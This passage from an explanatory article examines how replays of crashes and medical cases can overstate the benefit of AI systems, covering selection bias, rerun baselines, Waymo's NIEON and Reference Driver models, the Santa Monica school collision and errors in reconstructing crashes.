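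They compared the change in speed during the impact, which is closely related to the risk of injury. The average was 18.5 km/h in GIDAS but only 10.3 km/h in the simulated crashes. To see how much of this gap came from the database's rule on injuries, they used insurance records to estimate how many milder crashes were missing. They then fitted a curve for the chance that a crash with a given change in speed, Δv, would get into GIDAS:

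P(in the database) = e^(−4.1 + 0.437Δv) / (1 + e^(−4.1 + 0.437Δv))

The chance is about 13% for a Δv of 5 km/h, 57% for 10 km/h and 92% for 15 km/h. When the researchers filtered their simulated crashes through this curve, the average rose from 10.3 to 15.5 km/h. So the selection rule accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from faults in the driver model or the correction.

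The correction involves some guesswork, because Bärgman and colleagues had to assume the shape of the distribution for crashes that no insurer had recorded, and they adjusted part of it by hand. But raising the assumed share of damage-only crashes from 55% to 85% moved the average by only about 2 km/h.

An AI that avoids 80% of the crashes in a replayed database may not avoid 80% of crashes on the road. It might prevent many violent collisions while being involved in more minor ones, for instance by braking so abruptly that other cars run into it. A replay of injury crashes would show the reduction in violent collisions but miss most of the additional minor ones.

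Crash records are scarce, so researchers sometimes simulate crashes from near misses or everyday driving. Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe (2022), in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, tested whether such simulated crashes are a good substitute for real ones. They used near misses from SHRP2, the American driving study that Nuro also drew on, and drone recordings of ordinary traffic on German motorways. In each event they simulated a following driver who never braked, as if asleep, and hit the car ahead. Then they applied the same automatic emergency braking system to these crashes and to real ones from GIDAS.

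| Origin of the crashes | Crashes | Remaining with automatic braking | Share avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crashes | 134 | 22 | 84% |
| Near misses | 131 | 12 | 91% |
| Everyday driving | 378 | 11 | 97% |

The braking system was the same in all three rows of the table, so a developer could raise its score from 84% to 97% just by changing where the cases came from. The artificial crashes were easier because they mostly began with two cars travelling at similar speeds. The speeds differed by at most 10 km/h at the start of 89% of the everyday cases and 75% of the near misses, but only 13% of the real crashes. In real crashes, the driver had often come up fast behind slow or stationary traffic.

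Geography may explain part of the difference, since the near misses came from all types of American road and the real crashes from German motorways. But the everyday recordings also came from German motorways, and they differed the most. *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment* (Olleja, 2024) advises against generating crashes from either kind of data.

The bias doesn't always favour the AI. When Bärgman and colleagues added an emergency braking system to their own simulated crashes, it did worse than on the original 103 crashes, of which only seven remained. Seven is too few for a firm comparison, but the result is a reason not to assume that artificial cases are always easier.

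### Hard cases and typical patients

Medical researchers often choose cases because they are difficult. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a good example because the company has now tested it on two kinds of case. The system uses a language model to simulate a panel of doctors who ask questions, order tests and argue about the diagnosis.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) described the first version of the test, which used 304 cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published to teach doctors about puzzling illnesses. The AI or the doctor started with a short summary and had to request everything else from a program that held the case file. All the patients were seriously ill with something unusual. The researchers acknowledged that none were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they "could not measure false positive rates" and did not know whether the gains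 would carry over to everyday medicine.

The follow-up paper appeared in Science in October 2026, along with an announcement, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The researchers added a set of more typical emergency cases. On the hard cases, MAI-DxO made the right diagnosis in 83%, compared with 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and online references. On the emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

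The AI's lead fell from 47 percentage points on the hard cases to 33 on the emergency cases. It missed about a quarter as many diagnoses as the doctors on the hard cases (17% against 64%) and nearly two-fifths as many on the emergency cases (20% against 53%). The AI's score barely changed, and its lead shrank mostly because the doctors did better on the kind of patient they see more often.

A lead of 33 points is still large, and this study avoids one weakness of a replay. Its researchers did not pick cases because a doctor had got them wrong, so the results include cases that the doctors solved and the AI could have missed. But the emergency set may not be typical of all emergency patients. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, describes it as data on emergency admissions. If so, the set leaves out people whom doctors examined and sent home, many of whom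 had nothing seriously wrong. An AI could wrongly diagnose some of them with a rare disease, and that error, like a false alarm in cancer screening, would not show up in a set of sick patients.

### Replaying ordinary events and human successes

The obvious remedy is to replay events that went well. Olleja and colleagues did this on a small scale with the near misses from SHRP2. Besides turning them into crashes, they ran the braking system on the 131 original events, in which the driver had avoided the collision. The system still braked in 28 of them (21%). It braked in only four of the 378 everyday events, always at very low speed in a traffic jam.

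Needless braking can startle a driver or cause a collision from behind. The researchers also tried a version that waited until the driver could no longer steer comfortably around the car ahead. This cut the needless interventions from 28 to about 25, but it left 34 of the 134 real crashes instead of 22. A developer who replayed only crashes would choose the first version. With both sets of results, the developer can also see the drawbacks of each design, and in this case the version that waits still looks like the worse choice.

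Near misses can be useful even though they make unconvincing artificial crashes. They are difficult moments that a person handled, so an AI that can't handle them has an AI-specific failure. They also occur far more often than crashes. Developers still need a random sample of ordinary operation, because whoever selects the near misses might not count a closed lane or a stopped bus as one. Nuro's rerun of 250,000 miles of its own recordings is closer to such a sample than its replay of crashes is.

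The equivalent in medicine is to take patients as they arrive, including those who turn out to be well. Microsoft plans a study of this kind with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who examine the same patients independently. According to EconoTimes, the company has not given a start date.

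Holbrook and colleagues recommend that aviation collect examples of good performance as systematically as airlines now collect records of errors. British and Irish air traffic services already send observers to record what controllers do to keep a situation from becoming dangerous. Flight recorders hold similar evidence about pilots. In one flight, the NASA team could see that the crew reset the selected speed early enough to avoid passing through 1,000 feet too fast, although someone would have to ask the crew why they did it.

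Choosing flights on which something malfunctioned would be more efficient than replaying flights at random. But to show with 95% confidence that an automated system would mishandle fewer than one malfunction in 157,000, researchers would still need to replay about 470,000 malfunctions without the system failing once. Airlines handle that many in a little over a month, but too few are recorded, partly because the pilots and controllers whom the NASA team interviewed regarded coping with routine disturbances as part of the job and saw no reason to report it.

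## Whom the AI should be compared with

Waymo's software avoided 82% of the Chandler crashes in which it replaced the responder. The people it replaced had avoided none of them, but that is the wrong score to compare with 82%, because a file of fatal crashes doesn't include the ones people avoided. To test the premise that the AI beats a suitable human comparator, researchers need to know how well another person would have done in the same situations.

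### How often an equally good driver would fail again

If a city puts speed cameras at the ten junctions that had the most crashes last year, crashes there will usually fall even if the cameras do nothing. Some of the junctions are dangerous, but others had a run of bad luck that is unlikely to repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It affects replays too, because researchers choose cases in which a person failed, and bad luck is often part of the reason. A driver might have glanced at the radio just before a child stepped into the road. If the same situation happened again, that driver would probably be looking ahead.

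The rerun baseline is the share of past failures that an equally skilled person would avoid if given the same situations again. To calculate it, suppose that each situation has a probability q that a human driver will fail in it. If two identical drivers face it separately, the probability that both fail is q². Averaged over all situations, one driver fails at a rate of E[q], and both fail at a rate of E[q²]. The chance that the second driver fails where the first one did is therefore

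P(second fails | first failed) = E[q²] / E[q]

The rerun baseline is one minus this.

In an invented example, drivers fail half the time in 1% of situations (q = 0.5) and once in a thousand times in the other 99% (q = 0.001). Over a million situations, a driver fails 5,000 times in the 10,000 hard ones and 990 times in the 990,000 easy ones, or 5,990 times in all. If an equally good driver faced those 5,990 situations, they would fail in about 2,500 of the hard ones and one of the easy ones, or 42% of the total. The rerun baseline is the 58% in which this driver does not fail.

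In this example, a person who is no safer than the original driver "avoids" 58% of the failures. Over the full million situations, that person would also fail 5,990 times, but the replay would not include about 3,490 of these failures because they would happen in situations the original driver had handled.

If an AI scores 82% against a baseline of 58%, it repeats 18% of the past failures, while a person as good as those who originally failed repeats 42%. The AI therefore has 57% fewer failures than that person in these cases, not 82% fewer.

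The baseline depends heavily on how risk is spread across situations, as the formula shows when rewritten with the variance of q:

E[q²] / E[q] = E[q] + Var(q) / E[q]

How many past failures an equally good driver would avoid depends on how risk is spread across situations. The driver would avoid nearly all of them if every situation carried the same small risk, because each failure would be bad luck, but none if all the failures came from a few situations in which every driver fails. The table changes only the failure rate in the hardest 1% of situations and keeps the rate in the others at one in a thousand.

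| Failure rate in the hardest 1% | Failures an equal driver repeats | Rerun baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 87% |
| 50% | 42% | 58% |
| 90% | 81% | 19% |

If the top row applies, an AI that scored 82% does slightly worse than an ordinary person. Nobody can tell from the AI's score alone which row applies.

The answer also depends on what counts as the same situation. If a drunk driver hit a pedestrian, a rerun could replace that driver with another drunk driver, who might well fail again, or with a typical driver, who would probably be sober. The AI can't get drunk, which is a real benefit. But drunk drivers make up a far larger share of the drivers in fatal crash records than in ordinary traffic, so comparing the AI with the drivers in those records exaggerates its advantage over the average driver.

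### A driver who never looks away

Researchers can also build a model of a competent driver and run it through the same reconstructions. Waymo's model is NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. SAE International, an engineering society, published the follow-up to the Chandler study in April 2026, with NIEON as the attentive driver. In that follow-up, Scanlon and colleagues write that such a driver "does not exist in the human population". Real people are sometimes tired, drunk or looking at their phones.

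The simplest way to model a person's reaction is to use a fixed delay, and a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping does this. But people respond faster to a danger that is sudden and close than to one that develops slowly. It is also often unclear when the delay should start. If a car edges out of a side road, the danger might begin when its wheels turn or when it enters the lane.

NIEON deals with this by treating a reaction as a change of mind. For each type of conflict, Waymo's researchers write down what a driver would expect at first and the surprising alternative. For example, a driver would expect a car waiting to turn left to stay where it is, and the surprising alternative is that it is pulling out. Following a set of rules, the researchers mark by hand when the surprising evidence begins and ends. A statistical model then converts the time between these two points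 into a response time. The researchers fitted this model to recordings of real crashes and near misses in which the driver was watching the road.

Once NIEON responds, it brakes hard, reaching a deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared (about 0.85 g) in less than 0.3 seconds. The researchers also simulated it braking while swerving left or right, and discarded any swerve that would leave the road or hit a fixed object.

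They ran the model through the 16 Chandler conflicts in which Waymo's software had needed emergency braking or steering.

| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Collisions made less severe | 4 | 5 |
| Collisions not made less severe | 0 | 1 |
| Cut in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

The software and the NIEON model both avoided all seven conflicts that involved a pedestrian, a cyclist or a head-on approach. They differed only at intersections, where the software avoided five of nine collisions and the model avoided three. All six of the model's collisions involved another vehicle turning left, and in three of them the model had not begun to brake or steer before impact. According to Scanlon and colleagues, the software did better mainly because it responded earlier.

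The sample is very small. The difference in collisions avoided comes from two conflicts, and if the software and the model were equally good, the software would still do better in both a quarter of the time by chance. The results on severity are stronger. In all six conflicts where the software, the model or both crashed, the software had the lower risk of serious injury, which would happen by chance only one time in 64. But since all six were left turns, this is mostly evidence that the software reacts sooner than an attentive person when someone turns across its path.

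NIEON also uses a single response time for each conflict, so in any given conflict it either always crashes or never does. Real drivers vary in how quickly they respond, and the rerun baseline depends on that variation. Nuro's weighted measure accounts for this variation, so it is better suited to estimating the baseline.

### What NIEON takes from the software

Waymo's software drives until urgent action is needed, and then the NIEON model takes over at the same speed and in the same position. The comparison therefore isolates collision avoidance in an emergency. It can't show whether a person would have got into the conflict in the first place.

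This makes NIEON hard to beat in one respect, because it benefits from everything the software did well beforehand, such as obeying the speed limit. A real person who was speeding would have had less time to react, however attentive they were. The software had avoided 20 of the 39 responder crashes by ordinary driving. If we credit these to NIEON and add the 10 it avoided itself, its total is 30 of 39, or 77%, compared with 82% for the software. The software's lead shrinks to five percentage points, but two-thirds of NIEON's successes then come from Waymo's own careful driving.

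Having NIEON, the model of an attentive driver, take over at the software's speed can also make it too easy to beat. In one of the left-turn crashes, the original driver was travelling just below the speed limit, while Waymo's software approached at the limit. NIEON took over at the software's speed and could not slow down enough before the impact, so its risk of serious injury was slightly higher than in the real crash.

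To avoid this problem, Scanlon and colleagues suggest a test in which NIEON takes over from the original driver instead of from the software. This would show how much the driver's emergency response contributed to each crash. They also warn against assuming that everyone in a fatal crash reacted badly, since other factors may have made it fatal.

"The average driver" can mean someone with average reactions or someone with an average crash rate. Scanlon and colleagues point out that someone who always reacted in an average way would probably have far fewer crashes than a person with an average crash rate. Real drivers are sometimes much worse than their own average, for instance when they are distracted. A model with average reactions is therefore a safer driver than the average person.

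### A child outside a school in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on Friday 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the preliminary findings of the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents.

The Waymo car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left, and was travelling at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and hurried across the road behind the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car braked but struck her with the right side of its front. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

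Waymo said in a blog post the following week, *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, that the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated the safety benefit of its software. On these figures the difference is important, because a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

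Waymo reversed the replay by taking an event in which its AI had failed and putting a model of a human driver in the AI's place. Regression to the mean therefore works against the AI. If the software and the average driver were equally safe, we would expect the driver to do better in a case chosen because the software had failed. The modeled driver did worse, which is stronger evidence for the AI than a similar lead over humans in cases chosen because humans had failed.

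Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects to the comparison itself. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risk before the child came into view, because a child running out between cars is not unusual at school drop-off. NIEON measures how quickly a driver reacts once the child is visible, but not whether the driver should already have slowed down. Waymo doesn't name its model in its blog post, but if it used NIEON, the imaginary driver was also going 17 mph because that was the software's speed.

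Koopman makes the same point about a collision six days earlier, in which a robotaxi run by Zoox, another developer, hit a car door that someone had just opened. Zoox said contact was unavoidable. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have slowed down or moved over after seeing that somebody had just parked. He also told Axios, in *Robot vs. human*, that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

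A slightly lower approach speed could have prevented the Santa Monica collision. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and finishing speeds. The Waymo car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so that difference was 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is about 15.9. A car that approached at 15.9 mph or less, and braked just as hard over the same distance, would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl. This calculation is rough because it assumes that she would have moved in the same way and come into view at the same distance. A person who began to brake later than the software did would have needed to approach even more slowly to stop in time.

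The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, so the car was already well below the limit. But a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before that point, and the car would have left it roughly two seconds before hitting her. A driver who had stayed at 15 mph a little longer because children were nearby might not have hit her.

Koopman compares the car with a careful driver but doesn't show that most people would have driven that carefully. Many parents and commuters may drive past that school at more than 17 mph. Measuring their speeds at drop-off time would help to distinguish the claim that the car did better than a typical driver from the claim that it did as well as a careful one. Waymo's figure of 14 mph doesn't establish either claim, because it is based on a driver who is more attentive than most but can't choose the approach speed.

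Federal investigators are examining the same issue. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), five days after the collision. The agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time of day and the children nearby, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools. It also recorded that a crossing guard, other children and some double-parked vehicles were nearby. Local police said preliminary information indicated that the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

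The NTSB had video from the school and the car. Its preliminary findings of 3 March confirm the approach speed of 17 mph but don't give a speed at impact or a probable cause, or assess Waymo's claim about the attentive driver. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would help show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

### A model that makes its own plans

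Waymo has since introduced a more elaborate comparator called the Reference Driver. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe how it works and compare it with human data. Four of the seven authors work for Waymo and three for Delft University of Technology.

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that living things act to keep surprise low. Surprise here means anything that differs from what a creature expects and prefers. A driver expects to make progress, stay in lane and not hit anything, so an oncoming car that drifts across the centre line is surprising. The model gives each possible plan a score called expected free energy, which is low if the plan is likely to achieve the preferred outcomes or provide useful information about what is happening. The model chooses the plan with the lowest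 score it can find.

One of the simulated runs shows how this produces a reaction time. Two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front brakes hard. The modelled driver judges distance from how large the other car appears and can't detect very slow changes in its apparent size, so it takes 0.6 seconds to notice the braking. Surprise then builds for another 0.6 seconds before it reaches the threshold for making a new plan. Moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake takes 0.2 seconds, which brings the reaction time to 1.4 seconds. If the first plan goes badly, the model can make another, whereas NIEON carries out one set manoeuvre.

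Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three kinds of conflict:

- **A car ahead brakes.** They used a combined analysis of earlier experiments on braking times, along with data on how hard drivers brake in real traffic.
- **An oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane.** They used a simulator study at the University of Leeds, with 21 or 22 people in each of three versions.
- **A car turns right into the driver's path.** They used a simulator study in Guelph, Canada, with 26 people in each of two versions.

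Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to match people in the first two conflicts, then ran it on the third without changing them. This is a fairer test, since a model with enough adjustable settings can match almost any data it has been tuned on. In the third conflict, the model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's. Like them, it usually avoided a car that pulled out from a standstill but often hit one that never stopped. It crashed slightly less often than people in the harder version, perhaps because about 10% of the participants collided without any noticeable reaction. The researchers suggest that these participants may have been distracted.

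The model matched human drivers less closely in the Leeds study. When the oncoming car strayed only partly into the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Its reaction times also varied less than theirs, because every simulated driver had the same settings. This narrower spread is a weakness when estimating a rerun baseline.

The Leeds study also shows how much the chance of failure can differ between situations that look alike. Drivers had the same amount of time to react in all three versions. Most avoided the oncoming car when it crossed at a sharp angle or strayed only slightly into their lane, but most collided when it came straight at them. A file of the crashes from this experiment would mostly contain cases from the last version, and another group of equally good drivers would also crash in many of them.

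Testing new people in a simulator is probably the most direct way to measure a rerun baseline. They have to be new because people learn from their first attempt. In Guelph, each of the 52 participants faced three conflicts, but their reaction times and collision rates changed with repetition, apparently because they had begun to expect conflicts. Schumann and colleagues therefore used only each person's first response.

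The model's crash rate depends on choices the researchers made. When the oncoming car came straight at it, the model crashed in 82% of runs. The rate fell to 52% when Schumann and colleagues increased the number of plans it evaluated tenfold. They had limited the number of plans because people can't consider many options in a second or two, and the limited version matched the human results better. But if a developer used the model as a stand-in for human drivers, this one setting could change the crash rate an AI is compared with by 30 percentage points. It would determine whether an AI that crashed in 60% of such runs appeared safer than a human.

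Waymo describes the Reference Driver as a benchmark for a careful and competent human driver. The published comparisons show only that it behaves much like the people in these studies, who may not have been especially careful. The tests also involved only one other vehicle at a time, which never reacted to what the driver did.

Waymo also says that the model can represent proactive avoidance, which Koopman finds missing from NIEON. The published comparisons with people don't test this, because they measure responses after another vehicle has started to brake, drift or turn. To answer his objection, researchers could start the Reference Driver outside the school in Santa Monica, before the left turn, and let it choose its own speed past the queue of cars. They would first need to check that it slows down near schools as careful people do. Waymo is making the research code available for non-commercial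 use, so researchers outside the company could try this.

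## How accurate the reconstruction and the simulator must be

When researchers run an AI and a model of a human driver through the same reconstructed crash, an error in the reconstruction affects both results. If the simulated car pulls out half a second earlier than the real one did, the AI and the model both get half a second more to react than the real driver had. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the reconstruction is accurate, and how much they need depends on how narrowly the AI and the model each avoided the crash or failed to avoid it.

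### What three tenths of a second can change

Take a car travelling at 45 mph (20.1 metres per second), the highest speed limit in the Chandler study. Another vehicle pulls across its path and stops there. The car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. Its stopping distance is

d = v² / 2a = 20.1² / (2 × 7) = 28.9 metres

Suppose that in the simulation the car starts braking exactly 28.9 metres from the other vehicle. It just stops in time, and the researchers record an avoided crash. But suppose the other vehicle really appeared 0.3 seconds later. The car then travels another 6 metres before it brakes, so it reaches the other vehicle with 6 metres of braking still to do. Its speed at that point is

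√(2 × 7 × 6) = 9.2 metres per second, or just over 20 mph

| Delay in the other vehicle's appearance | Braking distance lost | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 2 metres | 12 mph |
| 0.2 seconds | 4 metres | 17 mph |
| 0.3 seconds | 6 metres | 21 mph |
| 0.5 seconds | 10 metres | 27 mph |

Impact speed rises with the square root of the delay, so even a delay of a tenth of a second produces a real collision. A car that stopped with 12 metres to spare would still have avoided the crash in every row of the table. The reconstruction and the simulator therefore need to be most accurate when the margin is small.

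The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how close some of the Chandler results were. In one of the mitigated crashes, Waymo's software hit a turning car at 13 mph. If it had approached at 45 mph and braked at 7 metres per second squared, braking about an eighth of a second earlier would have let it stop in time. In the motorcyclist's crash, where the impact was at 35 mph, it would have had to brake almost nine tenths of a second earlier. An error of 0.2 seconds in the reconstruction could therefore reverse the first result but not the second. These estimates ignore the chance that the other vehicle would have moved out of the way in the meantime. For the crashes the software avoided, Scanlon and colleagues say some margins were small but give no distances, so readers can't do the same calculation.

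### Errors in the record

Every reconstruction starts from whatever evidence survived. In Chandler the evidence varied from case to case, and Scanlon and colleagues accept that the quality of the records limits any conclusion drawn from the simulations.

A car's event data recorder records the car's speed and braking, but not where the other car was or when it came into view. If the recorder stores speed twice a second, a car at 45 mph travels 10 metres between readings. Video can show when the other car appeared, but researchers can only estimate speeds from it. In the earlier example, a car covered 10 metres in 15 frames of video, giving a speed of 60 km/h. Miscounting by one frame would change that to 56 or 64 km/h.

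If a police file has neither kind of evidence, investigators can estimate speed from the length of a skid mark, using v = √(2μgd), where μ is the grip between tyre and road, g is the acceleration due to gravity and d is the length of the mark. A car that skidded 20 metres to a stop started at 37 mph if the grip was 0.7, but at 34 mph if it was 0.6 or 40 mph if it was 0.8.

### Errors in the physical reconstruction

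An engineer has to turn this evidence into a continuous movement for each vehicle, and more than one movement may fit. Suppose the damage shows that a car hit another at 30 mph. Suppose also that the driver took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared. The driver might have approached at 40 mph and braked for 0.6 seconds, or approached at 50 mph and braked for 1.3 seconds. Both versions end in the same impact, but the other car pulled out 2.1 seconds before the collision in the slower version and 2.8 seconds before it in the faster one. An AI in the driver's place would have about two thirds of a second more to respond in the faster version.

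This problem is common. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, notes that the movements before impact in detailed crash databases are based mostly on assumptions. Studies of everyday driving can measure these movements directly but capture few crashes and hardly any severe ones.

The Chandler study used a single version of each crash, except where the timing of a traffic light was unknown. Scanlon and colleagues called this a limitation and left modelling uncertainty for later work.

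Errors in grip matter for the AI's own car too. If the road in the timing example allowed braking at 6 metres per second squared instead of 7, the car would hit the other vehicle at 17 mph, the same speed as after a 0.2-second delay.

### Errors in the simulated sensors

The AI can respond only to what its sensors detect, so the simulator has to reproduce their limits. Waymo's simulator modelled the sensors' range and field of view, the time they take to sweep across a scene, and the delay before the software can identify an object with high confidence. Waymo took the trees and buildings from its own map, which one of its cars had made by driving along the street at a different time, so a hedge could have been taller or shorter on the day of the crash.

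The larger gap is the missing traffic, which could have blocked the software's view. Trees and buildings did not delay its response in the four mitigated crashes, but Scanlon and colleagues could not say whether other vehicles would have delayed it.

They also simulated average sensor performance, which can hide crashes even if the average is exactly right. Suppose a car has 0.2 seconds to spare, and its sensors detect the other vehicle on time in nine encounters out of ten but 0.3 seconds late in the tenth. The average delay is only 0.03 seconds, so a simulation with average sensors would show the car stopping every time. In actual use, it would crash in one encounter out of ten, at about 12 mph using the numbers from the timing example.

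Repeating a simulation doesn't solve this. For each of the four mitigated crashes in Chandler, the risk of injury differed by less than 0.00001% across the five runs. That is good evidence that the simulator gives repeatable results, but real sensors vary far more. Scanlon and colleagues assume that the software's performance varies less than a human driver's, because software can't be drunk or distracted. This is plausible, but even a small variation matters when the margin is a tenth of a second.

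### Errors in how other people behave

The unresponsive other driver probably made Waymo's results look worse, but leaving out the rest of the traffic could have made them look better. In the simulations, the software avoided 12 of the responder crashes by braking or steering hard. On a real street, there might have been a car close behind or in the next lane, and avoiding the first collision could then have caused another.

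Researchers can add models of the surrounding drivers, but Wimmer and colleagues point out that each additional road user makes the simulation more complex, and the models must also be accurate.

### Replaying many versions of the same crash

The main remedy for an uncertain reconstruction is to run many versions that fit the evidence. In outline, researchers would:

1. List the quantities they don't know exactly, such as each vehicle's speed, the road's grip and the moment when the other driver pulled out, with a plausible range for each.
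2. Draw many combinations from those ranges.
3. Simulate each combination with the original drivers' actions, and discard any that does not reproduce the recorded crash.
4. Give more weight to the combinations that best match the evidence, such as the damage and the skid marks.
5. Put the AI in the driver's place in each remaining version, and add up the weights of those in which it avoids the crash.

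The result is a probability of avoidance for each crash instead of a yes or no. For example, suppose the only uncertainty is when the other vehicle appeared, and errors in this time follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds.

| Result of a single replay | Probability of avoidance |
|---|---|
| Avoided with 0.5 seconds to spare | 99% |
| Avoided with 0.1 seconds to spare | 69% |
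| Crashed by 0.1 seconds | 31% |

Suppose an AI avoids ten crashes by 0.1 seconds and fails to avoid two others by the same amount. Replaying each crash once gives a score of ten out of twelve, but adding up the probabilities that the AI would avoid each crash gives about seven and a half. The narrow failures partly offset the narrow successes, but the total still falls because there are more narrow successes.

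This calculation assumes that the errors in different crashes are independent, but an error in the simulator itself is shared by all of them. If the simulated sensors always detect cars 0.1 seconds too soon, the AI gets that advantage in every crash, and adding more crashes or more versions of each crash would not reveal it.

Wimmer and colleagues describe a German project that used a similar procedure. The police reports it used contained no speeds, so the engineers used a more detailed database to choose three possible values each for a vehicle's driving speed, collision speed and braking. For a crash between two vehicles, this gives 3⁶, or 729, versions. They kept only the versions in which the vehicles still collided.

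This filter is useful but doesn't make the remaining versions equally likely. Braking gently from a very high speed may produce a collision in the simulator but be rare on the road. Wimmer and colleagues therefore advise weighting each version by its estimated probability. They also point out that producing hundreds of versions of a crash doesn't make the set of cases more representative, since the number of real crashes stays the same.

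### Checking that the original crash happens again

Researchers should first rerun the original crash without the AI, then run it with the AI in the same simulator and compare the two results. Wimmer and colleagues strongly recommend the first run even when the records already give the impact speed. Without the first run, part of the apparent improvement might come from comparing a police investigator's estimate with a simulator's calculation.

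If the rerun simply moves each car along its recorded path, the cars will almost certainly collide, and the test will catch little more than mistakes in copying the data. In a more demanding rerun, the simulator calculates how the car moves from the driver's steering and braking. If the simulated car then stops short or misses the other vehicle, the inputs or the physics are wrong. Waymo had a person check by eye that its simulator reproduced each reconstruction properly.

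Even a perfect rerun leaves some doubt about how the crash happened. The 40 mph and 50 mph approaches in the earlier example would both pass, because both end in the same 30 mph impact. Only further evidence, such as a data recorder or skid marks, could show which one happened.

### Comparing simulated sensors with real ones

To test simulated sensors, engineers can rebuild a real car's recorded drive in the simulator and run the simulated sensors along the same route. They then compare when the real and simulated sensors first detected each object, how accurately they measured its position, and how often they missed something. They also need to check whether the driving software brakes at the same moment with both sets of data, since a small difference in detection may or may not affect what the car does.

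Scanlon and colleagues say that Waymo validates its sensor simulation against recorded sensor data, but they give no figures for how closely the two match. For a replay, the most useful figure would be the spread of detection times in scenes like those being replayed, such as a pedestrian stepping out at night. An average over ordinary daytime driving could be excellent without covering such difficult scenes.

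### How much the choice of driver model matters

The behavior of simulated people is often the least certain part of a replay. Bärgman, Boda and Dozza (2017), in *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes*, tested this with 34 real rear-end crashes. They simulated each crash with a driver-warning system and with an automatic braking system, using several models of driver behavior.

The choice of model greatly affected the share of crashes that the warning prevented, but had little effect on the result for automatic braking. This makes sense because a warning works only if the driver looks up and brakes, while automatic braking doesn't have to wait for the driver. Models built on similar ideas gave similar results, so agreement between two such models is weak evidence that either is right.

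A replay with a driverless car resembles one with automatic braking as long as everyone else follows a fixed path. The choice of model matters again when other drivers react or when the car is compared with a model of a person. It matters most for systems that advise a person.

A driver may also behave differently because of the system. In a later study of rear-end crashes from SHRP2, Bärgman and Victor combined the effect of a driver-assistance system's interventions with its effect on how drivers look away from the road. If drivers look away more because they trust the system, a replay that keeps their original glances will overstate the system's benefit.

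More recently, Olleja and his co-authors tested two driver models that a UN regulation on automated lane keeping uses to decide which crashes a "competent and careful" driver could prevent. They took 38 near-crashes from SHRP2 in which another car had cut in front of a driver, removed the driver's braking, and let each model respond instead.

One model waits until the other car has clearly left the middle of its lane and is less than two seconds from a collision. It then takes 1.15 seconds to start braking. On average it braked 0.5 seconds later than the real drivers, and it crashed in three of the 38 events. The other model projects both cars' paths forward and can brake gently early on. On average it braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the real drivers, sometimes when the other car had hardly moved sideways.

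The two models therefore differed by an average of 1.2 seconds in the same events, and a car at 45 mph travels 24 metres in that time. Olleja concludes that the slower model wasn't careful enough and that the faster one was at times too careful to be competent. The first conclusion is less secure, because the original drivers had avoided a collision in all 38 events and regression to the mean could account for some of the slower model's three crashes.

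### Building scenes from crash reports with AI

Engineers can spend many hours reconstructing one crash by hand, and researchers have begun to use AI to do it faster. *CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns American crash reports into scenes that a simulator can run. AI models that handle both text and images read the written account and the investigator's sketch, describe the roads and the vehicles' movements, and build the scene from a set of standard parts. A search program then chooses the speeds, distances and timings.

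In a test on 50 reports, 92% of the scenes contained a collision, compared with 8% when an AI model wrote the scene without this help. But the search program looks for values that bring the right vehicles close enough to collide, so the high collision rate mainly shows that the search worked. The other checks are more informative. The system included the right number of road users in 98% of scenes and gave them the right relative starting positions in just over 60%. In a separate test on 100 reports, it got the number of lanes right about half the time.

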